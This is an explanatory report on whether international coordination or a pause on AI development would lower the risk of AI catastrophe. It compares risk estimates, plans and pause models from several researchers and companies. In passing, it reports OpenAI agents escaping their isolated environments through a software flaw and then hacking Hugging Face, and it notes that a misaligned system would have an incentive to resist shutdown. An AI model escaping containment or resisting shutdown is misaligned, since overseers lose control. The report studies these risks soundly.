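# Would fast global coordination prevent an AI catastrophe?

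## What does it mean to say that AI risk depends on global coordination?

Several leading artificial intelligence (AI) companies say they want to build systems that outperform people at every kind of intellectual work. Some researchers think such systems, if they arrive soon, will cause human extinction or a future that people no longer control. Others put the chance near one in ten, and still others find the scenario far-fetched. Much of this debate is about whether the risk depends on global coordination, which means that catastrophe is likely unless states and companies gain joint control of AI development before anyone builds superintelligence, or AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks.

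The bluntest version comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) write that avoiding extinction would require "global coordination encompassing all relevant companies and governments". They include everyone because other developers could catch up with those that stopped. If the United States stopped alone, they estimate, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. These figures are rough, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the distance from today's frontier to superintelligence is unclear.

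The fear arises because developers train AI systems instead of coding their behaviour directly. Training adjusts hundreds of billions or trillions of numerical settings until the system performs well, and nobody can yet read a system's goals from those settings. A system may therefore pursue goals its developers never intended, which researchers call misalignment. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) stresses that a misaligned superintelligence could harm people without being hostile to them, for instance by consuming resources they need. Such a system would also have a strong incentive to stop anyone from switching it off, since that would thwart almost any aim it had. How likely this is remains disputed. The paper cites a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that the risk is large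 or that there is none.

To say that risk "depends on" coordination is to compare two conditional risks, that is, two probabilities of catastrophe, each given some state of the world. Call the risk with working coordination *r*₁, the risk without it *r*₀, and the chance that coordination happens *c*. The overall risk is then

*c* × *r*₁ + (1 − *c*) × *r*₀

and the claim is that *r*₀ is high while *r*₁ is much lower. A person's overall estimate does not reveal whether they believe this. Someone who puts the risk at 80% without coordination and 10% with it, and who is 90% sure that coordination will happen, arrives at 17%. So does someone who thinks the risk is 17% whatever governments do. The two should want very different policies.

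The word "unless" also implies only that coordination is necessary, and leaves open whether it would be sufficient. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) favours a worldwide halt, but lists among the halt's drawbacks that it is "not a complete strategy", because somebody still has to use the time to learn how to build safe systems.

### Why one careful developer is not enough

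Whoever builds AI faster keeps most of the gains, such as customers, investment and perhaps military advantage, but a catastrophe would harm everyone, including people who built nothing. Suppose, for illustration, that five developers each run an independent 4% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − 0.96⁵, or about 18.5%. If one developer stops out of conscience, it gives up its whole business but lowers the chance only to 1 − 0.96⁴, or about 15%. The risk may not fall at all if its customers and engineers move to the other four and those four speed up as a result. So each developer has little reason to stop alone, even though all five might gladly stop together. Social scientists call this a collective action problem.

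Rendall and colleagues argue that building advanced AI without regard for safety is faster and easier than building it safely, so a race diverts time and money from safety research and favours developers who skip it. Goodwill does not fully solve this problem, because responsible people will still disagree about what is safe. When any one of many developers can take a dangerous step alone, the least cautious of them decides the outcome for everyone. This is called the unilateralist's curse, and it gets worse with each additional capable developer.

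Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has written this reasoning into its rules. Earlier versions of its safety policy promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other companies did. In February 2026 the company dropped that unconditional promise. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that if one developer paused while others pressed on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research.

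Anthropic now commits to delaying development in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a model that can automate AI research, and it sees clear evidence that no competitor is close. The second is when every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risk, and Anthropic's own precautions fall short of theirs. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too. This is good evidence of how a leading developer sees its position, but Anthropic is an interested party. Every company in the race could use the same reasoning to justify continuing, and Anthropic concedes that the situation it describes has not yet arisen.

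Some people who accept the danger still favor competition. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should compete fiercely, because a country with a healthy lead can use part of it to work on safety at the critical moment and then negotiate from strength. Rendall and colleagues answer that this plan takes for granted that China would not attack first, that it would later submit or be defeated with bearable losses, and that Washington would care enough about safety to give up some of its lead. They also doubt that a full race is under way, since China does not obviously behave, at least in public, as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. If they are right, agreement may be easier than talk of a race suggests, although they warn that such talk could itself push China into racing.

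### What the words mean

In this report, "catastrophe" means human extinction or permanent loss of human control over the future, caused by AI. Much of the literature uses the word more broadly. Anthropic counts the "fundamental destabilization of global systems" as a catastrophic risk, and Barnett and Scher include AI-assisted terrorism and war between great powers. People could recover from most of these events, and the case for worldwide limits rests mainly on the outcomes they could not recover from.

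Superintelligence is a step beyond artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Rendall and colleagues define as AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. American officials use "superintelligence" more loosely. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the "super intelligence" accord President Trump and six AI companies signed in September 2026 concerns internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord's title does not mean that anyone has built superintelligence in the strict sense.

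Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from automating AI research to superintelligence. Scher and colleagues think it could take months or a few years, because each generation of systems would help build the next. Other scholars reject the idea that AI progress would accelerate this quickly. A short takeoff would leave governments very little time to react once they noticed it.

Coordination means that AI developers and states limit their AI development together, by treaty, law or mutual restraint. The Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes possible agreements ranging from a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, through shared testing of models before release, to a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself. The strong form of coordination is global control, in which states together have the power to limit who may build advanced AI and how fast.

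In a pause, nobody advances the capabilities of the most advanced, or "frontier", AI systems. In a slowdown, which companies call "pacing", progress continues at a deliberately reduced rate. The difference matters because a person can want one and oppose the other. Anthropic's chief executive, for example, calls for pacing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He writes that pacing means companies take enough time to make their models safe and have outside evaluators confirm it, and that it does not mean halting model training. MIRI's researchers want development to stop, possibly for decades.

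The question is current in December 2026 because the people building AI have begun to ask for restraint. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September. No binding slowdown exists. The September accord is voluntary, and in November *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) offered only an early outline of possible legislation.

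### Controlling development and containing a model

Writers on AI use "control" in two senses. Political control means deciding who may build which systems, and how fast. Technical control means keeping a particular model inside the limits that its developer has set, for example by cutting it off from the internet.

Technical containment of AI systems failed repeatedly in 2026. According to WYSO's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026), over several months more than 1,000 of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks without supervision) exploited at least one unknown software flaw to escape the isolated environments in which the company was running them. Some of them then hacked Hugging Face, a platform for open-source software, with one agent leading the attack and about 700 following.

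Better isolation might have stopped those agents, but it would have done nothing about a more capable model in somebody else's data centre. A treaty could keep a developer from training such a model, or make the developer wait until it had tested its safeguards, but it cannot contain a system that is already running. Barnett and Scher therefore treat the two tasks separately. They class the hunt for an escaped model as emergency work, and argue that emergency measures are not enough because the field also needs a sustained halt in which to mature. The two kinds of control still affect each other, since an agreement can require good containment from everyone who signs it, and a visible escape may persuade governments that they need an agreement.

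### The chain of conditions

Even if the world should coordinate, whether coordination would prevent a catastrophe depends on at least six further conditions. Each can be partly met, and they affect one another. An imperfectly enforced agreement might still provide a useful extra year, and a single frightening accident could make both rival governments and domestic politicians more willing to act.

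1. Extra time must reduce the risk. Amodei thought that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He now believes that an extra year or two, spent on safety research, could greatly reduce the risk. MIRI's researchers think the work may take decades. If the research goes nowhere, a delay only moves the date.

2. The limits must be checkable. Rivals who distrust each other need verification, the means by which each party checks that the others are keeping the agreement. Training a frontier model takes thousands of costly, specialised chips, which gives inspectors something to count. Better algorithms could shrink that number.

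3. The limits must begin early enough and last long enough. An agreement that starts in the middle of a takeoff may come too late, and one that collapses before safety research has caught up leaves the original danger in place. Rendall and colleagues expect that algorithms will in the long run improve to the point where developers can build superintelligence on widely accessible hardware. That would put a term on any agreement that works by controlling chips.

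4. Rivals must accept them. Each government has to prefer shared limits to a race that it might win, and has to believe that the other side will keep its word. Companies face the same choice on a smaller scale.

5. Politics must permit them. Scher and colleagues, who drafted a full treaty text, conceded in 2025 that the political will to adopt it did not exist. The Trump administration is among the critics of AI regulation who cite the risk of losing ground to competitors.

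6. The cure must not be worse than the disease. By its designers' own account, the MIRI treaty would forgo useful AI, give up the American lead, risk leaking secrets to inspectors and open some paths to authoritarian rule. Barnett and Scher rate the danger of locking in a bad political order, such as a stable worldwide dictatorship, as medium under a global halt. They give the same rating to a world of light regulation like today's, so on their own reckoning a halt would lower the risk of losing control to AI without making that political danger any smaller.

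## How much do risk estimates fall if the world coordinates?

The formula given earlier also shows how far coordination lowers a risk estimate. The letters change here: *q* is the chance that the world coordinates, *c* is the risk of catastrophe if it does, and *n* is the risk if it does not. The overall risk is

*R* = *q* × *c* + (1 − *q*) × *n*

or, rearranged, *n* − *q* × (*n* − *c*). The second form starts with the risk in an uncoordinated world and takes off the gap between the two risks, multiplied by the chance that coordination happens.

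Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research estimates in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025) that the risk of an AI takeover is 7% with strong international cooperation and 75% if hardly anyone makes a dedicated effort to prevent one. With 7% as *c* and 75% as *n*, a 10% chance of coordination (*q*) gives an overall risk of 68.2%, and a 50% chance gives 41%. Each extra percentage point of *q* lowers the overall risk by 0.68 percentage points.

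So someone who accepts both figures but thinks an agreement is unlikely should be nearly as worried as if no agreement were possible. But the calculation is only an illustration, and it overstates the effect of coordination. The 75% figure is for a world with no agreement and almost no safety effort of any kind, so some of the 68-point gap must come from the lack of safety effort.

### Between full cooperation and no effort

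Greenblatt describes five plans, in order of how much political will each needs. Several end in a handover, when people let AI systems take over the work of making later systems safe.

| Plan | Political will it assumes | Lead time for safety work | Use of that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Strong international cooperation | 10 years | Heavy investment in safety and a slow, controlled takeoff |
| B | The US government secures a lead | 1–3 years | A focused safety effort |
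| C | A leading AI company is willing to spend its lead | 2–9 months | Work on misalignment, then a fast and possibly shaky handover |
| D | A small team inside a company, with little support from the institution | No lead to speak of, and limited compute | Getting safety research out of the AI systems and preparing a plausibly safe handover |
| E | Almost none | None | Trying to create political will |

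Only Plan A is global coordination. "No coordination" therefore covers everything from a determined American government to near-total neglect, and *n* should be the average risk across those cases, weighted by how likely each is if Plan A fails. That average reaches 75% only if Plan E is certain to follow. If it were 40% instead, each point of *q* would remove 0.33 of a point of risk, about half as much as before.

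Despite the wide gap between his best and worst cases, Greenblatt concludes that people should mostly work on Plans C and D, which depend on the staff and leaders of AI companies. The formula helps explain why this is consistent. On his extreme figures, raising *q*, the chance of coordination, by one point reduces risk by 0.68 points. If that chance is 10%, lowering *n*, the risk without coordination, by one point reduces overall risk by 0.9 points, because there is a 90% chance that the world doesn't coordinate. Neither is obviously the better target, so the choice depends on which number a given person can change. An engineer at a leading company may be able to lower *n* but have no effect on *q*, while the reverse could be true for a diplomat.

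### Counting the ways to survive

Another way to estimate the risk is to list the ways humanity could survive and ask how likely each is to fail. In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne start from an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives only if at least one premise is false. They identify four main ways that could happen and treat each as a layer of protection that would be enough on its own.

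The layer that requires the least human effort is a technical plateau, in which the science proves too hard for anyone to ever build a dangerous system. Cappelen and colleagues doubt this will happen, partly because AI may speed up its own improvement. They add that the danger may not require superintelligence, since millions of human-level systems in charge of economies and weapons could be enough.

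People could also ban the research, an outcome the paper calls a "cultural plateau". This is the layer closest to global control, but it is far more demanding than Plan A. The paper looks thousands of years ahead, so the ban would have to remain stable for that long. It would also need a boundary that governments can enforce, and a ban on AGI alone would leave that boundary fuzzy. The surer options, such as outlawing all machine learning or even programming languages, are drastic. Governments might adopt a ban after reflection, on the advice of persuasive AI systems, or after an accident.

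If neither plateau arrives, alignment could still save people if powerful AI systems exist but don't aim to destroy anyone. Indifference to people would be enough, but competition between AI systems and people for resources and control would be an obstacle. Indifference also may not last, because if a powerful system left people alone, companies would go back to developing one they could use.

The last layer is oversight, in which people reliably detect and disable any system that aims to destroy them. Most oversight tools rely on something fallible, such as a human supervisor or an off switch. Small chances of failure add up over thousands of years, and there will be periods when new capabilities develop faster than the means of controlling them.

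Cappelen and colleagues calculate the probability of destruction by multiplying the chances that each of the four layers fails, given that any earlier layers have failed. They do this for several imaginary forecasters and get very different results. The last column below extends their calculation by setting the chance of a ban to zero and changing nothing else.

| Forecaster | Technical plateau | Ban | Alignment | Oversight | Chance of destruction | The same with no chance of a ban |
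|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% | 12.5% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% | 27% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.88% | 68.4% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.61% | 72.9% |

A ban lowers the risk estimate most for a forecaster who thinks a ban is fairly likely and doubts the alternatives would work. The cultural plateau fan's estimate falls by about 20 percentage points. The alignment fan also gives a ban a fair chance, but their estimate falls by only about 5 points, because they expect alignment and oversight to prevent most of the same disasters anyway.

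These figures are based on assumed probabilities, not measurements. The strong optimist gives each layer nine times the chance of working that the pessimist does, and over four layers this makes their risk estimates differ by a factor of 6,561. Cappelen and colleagues also consider a hesitant pessimist, who gives each layer a 5% to 25% chance of working, and they report a risk of roughly 24% to 81%. The 24% appears to be an error, since four layers at 25% leave a risk of about 32%.

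Their firmer claim is that believing the risk is below 5% takes a surprising amount of confidence. Suppose someone gives the two plateaus together an 80% chance, which is generous. That leaves a 20% chance that extremely powerful AI arrives, so to keep the overall risk under 5%, that person must believe that alignment or oversight would work at least 75% of the time. This does not prove that the risk is above 5%, and plenty of people do have that confidence, but they have to defend it.

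Under this method, an agreement that only slows AI down does not count as a ban, because powerful systems still arrive. Plan A would instead lower the risk by giving researchers time to improve alignment and oversight. If a coordinated slowdown raised the alignment fan's 50% for alignment to 70% and the 40% for oversight to 60%, the risk would fall from 21.6% to 8.6% without a ban. This calculation assumes that the extra time would produce those gains.

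The layers also affect one another. A world that has tried and failed to ban dangerous AI is probably competitive and distrustful, with companies less willing to spend time on safety work. Alignment and oversight should therefore be less likely to succeed there than in general, so multiplying each layer's general chance of failure will underestimate the risk.

The risk looks smaller with each item a writer adds to a list of ways to survive, but bigger with each item added to a list of things that must go right. The Effective Altruism Forum post *we need breadth first ai safety plans* takes the second approach to Google's April 2025 safety plan and counts eight conditions that must all hold. If each had a 90% chance and they were independent, all eight would hold 43% of the time. An international agreement can appear in either kind of list, because it can be treated as another way to survive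 or as another condition that must hold.

### MIRI's four trajectories

Barnett and Scher, who argue for a worldwide halt, rate the risks of four trajectories as low, medium or high instead of giving probabilities. In "Off Switch and Halt", countries jointly build the means to monitor and stop dangerous AI work, and later use them. In the "US National Project", the US government races to build superintelligence and to control AI development everywhere. "Light-Touch" leaves most decisions to companies, and MIRI's *Summary* of the argument likens it to the situation in April 2026. In "Threat of Sabotage", countries hold one another back by threatening to wreck any project that gets too far ahead.

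Barnett and Scher rate the danger of losing control of AI as low under a halt, medium under the threat of sabotage, and high in their other two scenarios, one of which is a national project. They expect a national project to reduce misuse by terrorists, because fewer people would have access to the technology, but they also rate its risk of war as high. They conclude that only the halt has an acceptable level of risk.

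That conclusion depends partly on their definition of a halt, which is a worldwide moratorium that lasts until the field has justified confidence that work can resume without catastrophic risk. Such a halt has largely succeeded already, so a low risk rating is to be expected. They list "difficult to implement" among its drawbacks, but the rating does not cover a halt that half the world ignores or that collapses after five years. Their *c* is therefore the risk if coordination works, which is lower than the risk if governments merely attempt it. They are also rating a policy they advocate.

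The sabotage scenario is rated as having a lower risk of loss of control than the national project or Light-Touch, even though rivals in it need not trust each other or sign anything. If fear alone can slow development, some of the benefit that people credit to agreements could come without one. But the same ratings give the scenario a high risk of war. MIRI also doubts that the arrangement would be stable, because each side must be able to see and disrupt the other's projects in time, and countries could still build dangerous systems for economic reasons. MIRI thinks there is probably no safe route through advanced AI without some coordination.

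### What a headline figure assumes

People often call a personal estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe a "P(doom)". It is usually a single number, which could be *R*, *n*, or something in between. The philosopher Toby Ord's estimates are among the best known, and readers can easily mistake one for another.

In a podcast interview about his 2020 book *The Precipice* (80,000 Hours' *#72*), Ord explained why he put the risk from AI at about 10% over the next century. He saw a 50% chance that people would create something more intelligent than humanity, and a 20% chance that they would then lose control of their future. He put the total existential risk at one in six, assuming that people would recognise the dangers and do a good deal about them. He thought it would be about twice as high with business as usual.

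So Ord's headline figure is closer to *R* than to *n*. A reader who treats it as the risk of doing nothing and then subtracts the benefit of a treaty counts part of that benefit twice. Someone else's 20% might look twice as alarming as Ord's 10% even if the two estimates differ only in whether they include a response.

Ord's estimate also dates from 2020, when a 50% chance of AI more intelligent than humanity matched the typical expert view. That chance looks low now that several companies are trying to build such systems soon. Raising it to 90% and leaving the other factor unchanged would take his overall estimate from 10% to 18%. Ord said the evidence was so thin that a small amount of it could shift someone's estimate by a factor of five.

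The three estimates are of different events, so their average would mean very little. Ord counts any permanent loss of humanity's potential, and says he is not claiming that AI would kill everyone. Greenblatt's figures are for an AI takeover. Cappelen and colleagues count extinction, near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. They count cases where AI systems hold political power but people still run their private lives as survival, although these are catastrophes as this report defines the term.

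### The case that the risk is low anyway

Everything so far treats *n* as high. If it is low, coordination has little to remove, however well it works.

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and later joined Anthropic, argued in 2023 that "success without dignity" is possible. He estimated that people would have more than a 10% chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if AI safety research hardly grew and produced no surprising insights. He argued that systems of roughly human ability might be easy to align using measures that companies would want anyway, such as more accurate feedback in training and AI "watchdogs" that look for faults in other AI systems. Well-behaved systems would then greatly outnumber misaligned ones, and could work on safety, find holes in computer security, or demonstrate the danger clearly enough to persuade governments to adopt strict standards.

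Karnofsky acknowledged that AI might improve too fast for any of this, or that a few hostile systems could do more harm than many friendly ones could prevent. He thought each objection plausible but less than 50% likely to be right. He was optimistic partly because developers at the time trained models mostly by having them predict human writing. He expected training to shift towards rewarding results on long tasks, which he considered more dangerous. That shift has since happened, which weakens his case somewhat.

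His argument is a good reply to anyone who puts *n* at 99%. It does not contradict Greenblatt, because a chance of survival above 10% is compatible with a 75% risk. It also allows for some coordination, since one of its good outcomes is a government-backed system of standards and monitoring.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) offer a more thorough challenge in *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, and regard the usual idea of superintelligence as incoherent. They think people can stay in control of AI without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs, and warn that policies designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. They give no probabilities for these claims, but a reader convinced by their argument would set *n* low.

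Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, apply the same outlook to a period of much stronger AI. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but they still think people and organisations will set the pace of change. A new drug, for instance, needs clinical trials however quickly AI discovers it. They complain that some of the industry's strongest critics share its belief that superintelligence would overcome such obstacles, and so rely mainly on slowing AI down for safety. Kapoor and colleagues would put more effort into resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, although they grant that slowing change can provide valuable time.

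Kapoor and colleagues also have some evidence on how soon a takeoff might come. In their tests, frontier AI agents attempted open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. The researchers see a growing gap between AI performance on such work and on tasks whose results are easy to check, where progress has been rapid. If takeoff depends on open-ended research, governments may have more time than many forecasts allow. The researchers call these first results and plan to repeat the tests with newer models.

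The bottleneck argument applies best to the benefits of AI, which depend on hospitals, courts and employers changing how they work. It is less reassuring about a misaligned system, which may not need anyone's cooperation. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face did not need an institution to adopt them. Still, hacking a company is far from taking permanent control of the world, and people who put *n* at 75% have to explain why society would fail to react at each step in between.

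Much of the disagreement, then, is about *n*. Greenblatt and MIRI both think the risk would be low under the coordination they each have in mind, and someone who regards AI as normal technology has no reason to think otherwise. For someone who puts *n* at 1%, even perfect coordination could remove only one percentage point of risk. That reduction might still be worthwhile given the stakes, but *R* measures only the chance of catastrophe, and the downsides of achieving coordination would have to be weighed against it.

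### Why coordinated worlds might be safer

Even if everyone agreed on *c* and *n*, it would be wrong to read the gap between them as the effect of coordination, because the worlds in which states coordinate may be safer for other reasons.

*The Precipice Revisited* uses climate change to illustrate two ways a risk can fall. The danger of extreme warming has fallen partly because people acted, and emissions are now well below the worst path that scientists considered. Ord calls this a causal change. The danger has also fallen because scientists learned that the climate is probably less sensitive to carbon dioxide than they had feared, which he calls an evidential change. In 2020 they thought that doubling the concentration would probably warm the planet by 1.5°C to 4.5°C. They have since narrowed that range to between 2.5°C and 4°C, which makes the most extreme outcomes less likely.

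News of a working AI agreement would lower risk estimates for two reasons. The agreement would restrain developers, and it would be evidence that the dangers had been plain enough to persuade rival governments, that takeoff had been slow enough for diplomats to keep up, and that the people in charge were fairly competent. Each of these conditions would lower the risk even without an agreement.

A made-up example shows how much this can matter. Imagine two equally likely kinds of world:

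- Where AI gives clear warnings, coordination has a 50% chance, and the risk is 10% with it and 30% without it.
- Where the warnings are faint, coordination has only a 10% chance, and the risk is 60% with it and 80% without it.

Coordination lowers the risk by exactly 20 points in each kind of world. But the average risk is 18% across all the coordinated worlds and 62% across all the uncoordinated ones. This 44-point gap is more than twice the true effect because five in six of the coordinated worlds had clear warnings to begin with. Making coordination certain in both kinds of world would cut the overall risk from 49% to 35%, not to 18%.

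The same problem affects detailed scenarios. *Introducing Plan A*, a July 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, presents a road map by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the AI 2027 scenario. The story begins on course for a poorly controlled takeoff, then assumes that America gains some extra foresight and determination. The post acknowledges this and calls the plan a wish list, not a prediction. A government with that much foresight would probably manage AI better even if no other country joined in, so a good ending does not show how much coordination contributed.

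The bias can also be in the opposite direction. Governments might agree only when they are badly frightened, in which case coordinated worlds would be unusually dangerous and a simple comparison would understate what the agreement achieved. Nobody knows which effect is larger. Anyone who quotes a figure for *c* should at least say whether it describes a world that coordinated by itself or one that somebody caused to coordinate.

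In the 80,000 Hours interview, Ord asked the second kind of question when he considered how much total existential risk would fall if war between great powers were ruled out for a century. He guessed about a tenth, partly because countries would cooperate better. A tenth of his one-in-six total is about 1.7 percentage points, far less than the 68 in the opening example. The two figures are not directly comparable, because peace does not guarantee an agreement on AI and Ord started from a much lower total. But unlike a comparison of scenarios, his question is about causes.

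Ord also pointed out that these effects overlap, so they cannot be added together. Better alignment would lower *n*, which would leave less risk for an agreement to remove. So safety research and a treaty could each halve the risk on their own without eliminating it together.

Forecasts are also awkward here because people react to them. A widely believed warning that *n* is 75% might frighten governments into an agreement. Catastrophe would then become less likely, and the warning would look foolish in hindsight even if it had been correct. In the interview, Ord considered the hope that nobody would finish building something that was obviously going to destroy them, but it did not comfort him much. Some planners saw the prospect of mutual destruction as a point in favour of nuclear weapons. With AI, he expected the arguments to remain uncertain, so that some people would think even a well-founded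 20% risk worth taking. Estimates would also vary from person to person, which creates a risk of the unilateralist's curse.

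## How does extra time reduce the risk, and how much is needed?

Extra time makes AI safer if safety research continues while capabilities stand still. If a company postpones training its next model by a year, it can train the same model using the methods researchers developed during that year for shaping the model's goals and checking them. Later models will be safer too if the same methods still work on them.

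Some people expect AI systems to do most of this research. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, argues in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that calendar time would still matter, even though automated researchers are valuable because human ones are scarce and slow.

### Danger from standing still and from moving forward

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, quantified this mechanism in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026). Gan models a takeoff that starts when an AI fully automates software engineering and ends when one outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In the model, catastrophe means an irreversible loss of human control, which can come from two sources.

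State hazard is the danger of having a model of a given ability in the world. Each month that the model runs gives it more chances to act against its developers' intentions. Step hazard is the danger of training a model stronger than any existing one, whose properties nobody yet knows. It depends on how far capabilities advance, not on how long the advance takes. A pause stops step hazard, but state hazard continues because the existing models are still running.

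In Gan's model, the hazard at any moment is

[*h* + *k* × *v*] × e^(−*S*)

where *h* is the current model's state hazard, *k* is the step hazard per unit of capability gained, *v* is the speed of progress and *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. A pause sets *v* to zero. Adding about 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) to *S* halves both kinds of hazard.

If *S* never grows, going slower can increase the risk, because developers still take all the same steps and the world spends longer with each dangerous model. Gan simulated a rule that holds capability research to 7.7% of a company's compute, which lengthens an 18-month takeoff to 30 months. If safety research produces no new knowledge, this rule raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

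### From 75% to 40%

Unlike probabilities, hazards can be added up over time. A cumulative hazard *H* gives a probability of 1 − e^(−*H*), so a 75% risk corresponds to an *H* of ln 4, or about 1.39, and a 40% risk to about 0.51. Cutting the risk from 75% to 40% therefore means reducing *H* by about 0.88, or 63%.

Both percentages come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026. The group supposed, "for the sake of example", that a full-speed takeoff would last 18 months and carry a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and that regulation could lower that chance to around 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. The regulation would limit each company's monthly risk, as judged by outside assessors. Gan replaced it with a 12-month pause at the start of takeoff, which makes the example possible to calculate.

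During Gan's pause, safety research keeps its usual 5% share of compute, and development then resumes along its original path. For the risk to end up at 40%, each month of research has to remove 8.3% of the remaining later hazard. Over twelve months, this multiplies the later hazard by 0.356, cutting it from 1.386 to 0.493. Running the existing model during the pause adds 0.018, for a total of 0.511, which corresponds to a 40% risk.

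Gan chose the 8.3% to produce the 40%, so this is not evidence that a year's pause would have that effect. Nobody has measured how much hazard a month of safety research removes. The length of the takeoff and both probabilities are the AI Futures Project's judgements. Gan assumed that half of the danger comes from each kind of hazard and that three quarters of it falls in the last three months. The growth of compute is the input closest to data. The amount used to train AI models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s, and Gan assumes that a company's total compute grows at the same rate.

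The estimate depends heavily on that missing number. The table below shows the results of Gan's formula for longer pauses and for less productive research, with the full-speed risk kept at 75%.

| Length of pause | Research as productive as Gan assumes | Half as productive | A tenth as productive |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 1 year | 40% | 57% | 72% |
| 2 years | 18% | 41% | 69% |
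| 5 years | 3% | 14% | 61% |
| 10 years | 3% | 6% | 49% |

In the first column, waiting longer than five years reduces the risk by almost nothing, because the remaining 3% comes from running the existing model during the wait. In the last column, the risk is still about one in two after ten years. All three columns rest on the assumption that a month of research removes the same proportion of hazard in the tenth year as in the first, which is probably too optimistic because researchers would be studying the same models throughout.

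The risk left after a pause also depends on the starting risk. Gan notes that the forecasting group Samotsvety put the chance of a misaligned takeover by 2100 at 25%, and that median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are 5% to 10%. The same one-year pause would reduce a full-speed risk of 25% to about 10%, and a risk of 10% to about 4%.

### Promising safety without knowing how well research works

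Gan mainly asks what a regulator can promise before anyone knows how productive safety research is. The regulator wants to keep the monthly hazard below a ceiling and to have no stage of development arrive more than 12 months late, roughly the time a rival would need to catch up. The model includes this deadline but no rival. Gan counts a promise only if it holds at every level of productivity that the regulator cannot rule out, including the lowest.

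In the worked scenario, the ceiling is 0.0492 a month for the whole industry, or about 1.6% for each of three companies. Without any safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard would be 2.82 a month, which is 57 times the industry ceiling. Reducing it to the ceiling takes about 5.8 halvings. If safety research is as productive as the 75%-to-40% example implies, and uses all of a company's compute, each halving takes 2.9 months, for a total of about 17 months. The deadline allows 30 months, which is 18 months of takeoff plus 12 months of permitted delay. If the research is less than 57% as productive as assumed, no policy can meet both the ceiling and the deadline.

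Even that figure is optimistic, because it leaves no compute for development. Gan proposes a plan that allows for development, in which the company devotes all of its compute to safety for a year and then follows its original development path a year late. By then its compute has quadrupled, so the capability research that would have taken half of its compute takes only an eighth, and the rest can stay on safety. The company can keep both promises under this plan if productivity is at least 69% of the assumed value. It is an open question whether any plan works between 57% and 69%.

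At the 69% mark, the plan leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe. Customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years, including all of it in the first two. Better evidence would reduce this loss. A regulator who could rule out any productivity below the assumed value could guarantee the same ceiling on risk with 7.5 months of learning, and customers would lose only 4.1% of the five-year value.

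This plan reduces the risk much more than the pause that left it at 40%, though both last a year, because the company uses its compute differently. At the assumed productivity, a 12-month pause leaves a 40% risk if safety research keeps its usual 5% of compute. The risk falls to 15% if safety also gets the compute freed from capability research, and to 9% if it gets all the company's compute. Keeping all the spare compute on safety after development resumes brings the risk down to 2%. These numbers depend on the same guesses as before, but they suggest that an agreement that specifies only the length of a pause could miss most of the benefit.

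### One year, ten years or longer

Amodei makes the most prominent claim that a short delay would be enough. He says a well-used year or two could greatly reduce the risk, now that researchers can learn more from models than they could in 2023. He doesn't quantify the reduction. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he would use the time to improve operations, alignment, testing, and interpretability, which is the study of what happens inside a model.

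His claim fits the first column of the table above, where two years cut the risk from 75% to 18%. But research could have become more productive, as he believes, without being productive enough for that column to apply.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project writes in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He does not think researchers are a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with help from AI systems. His colleague Daniel Kokotajlo proposes roughly a decade of slower, transparent development, according to Rodriguez and Cox. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that careful engineering solves most of the problems with today's systems, but he considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate for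 the systems that come next.

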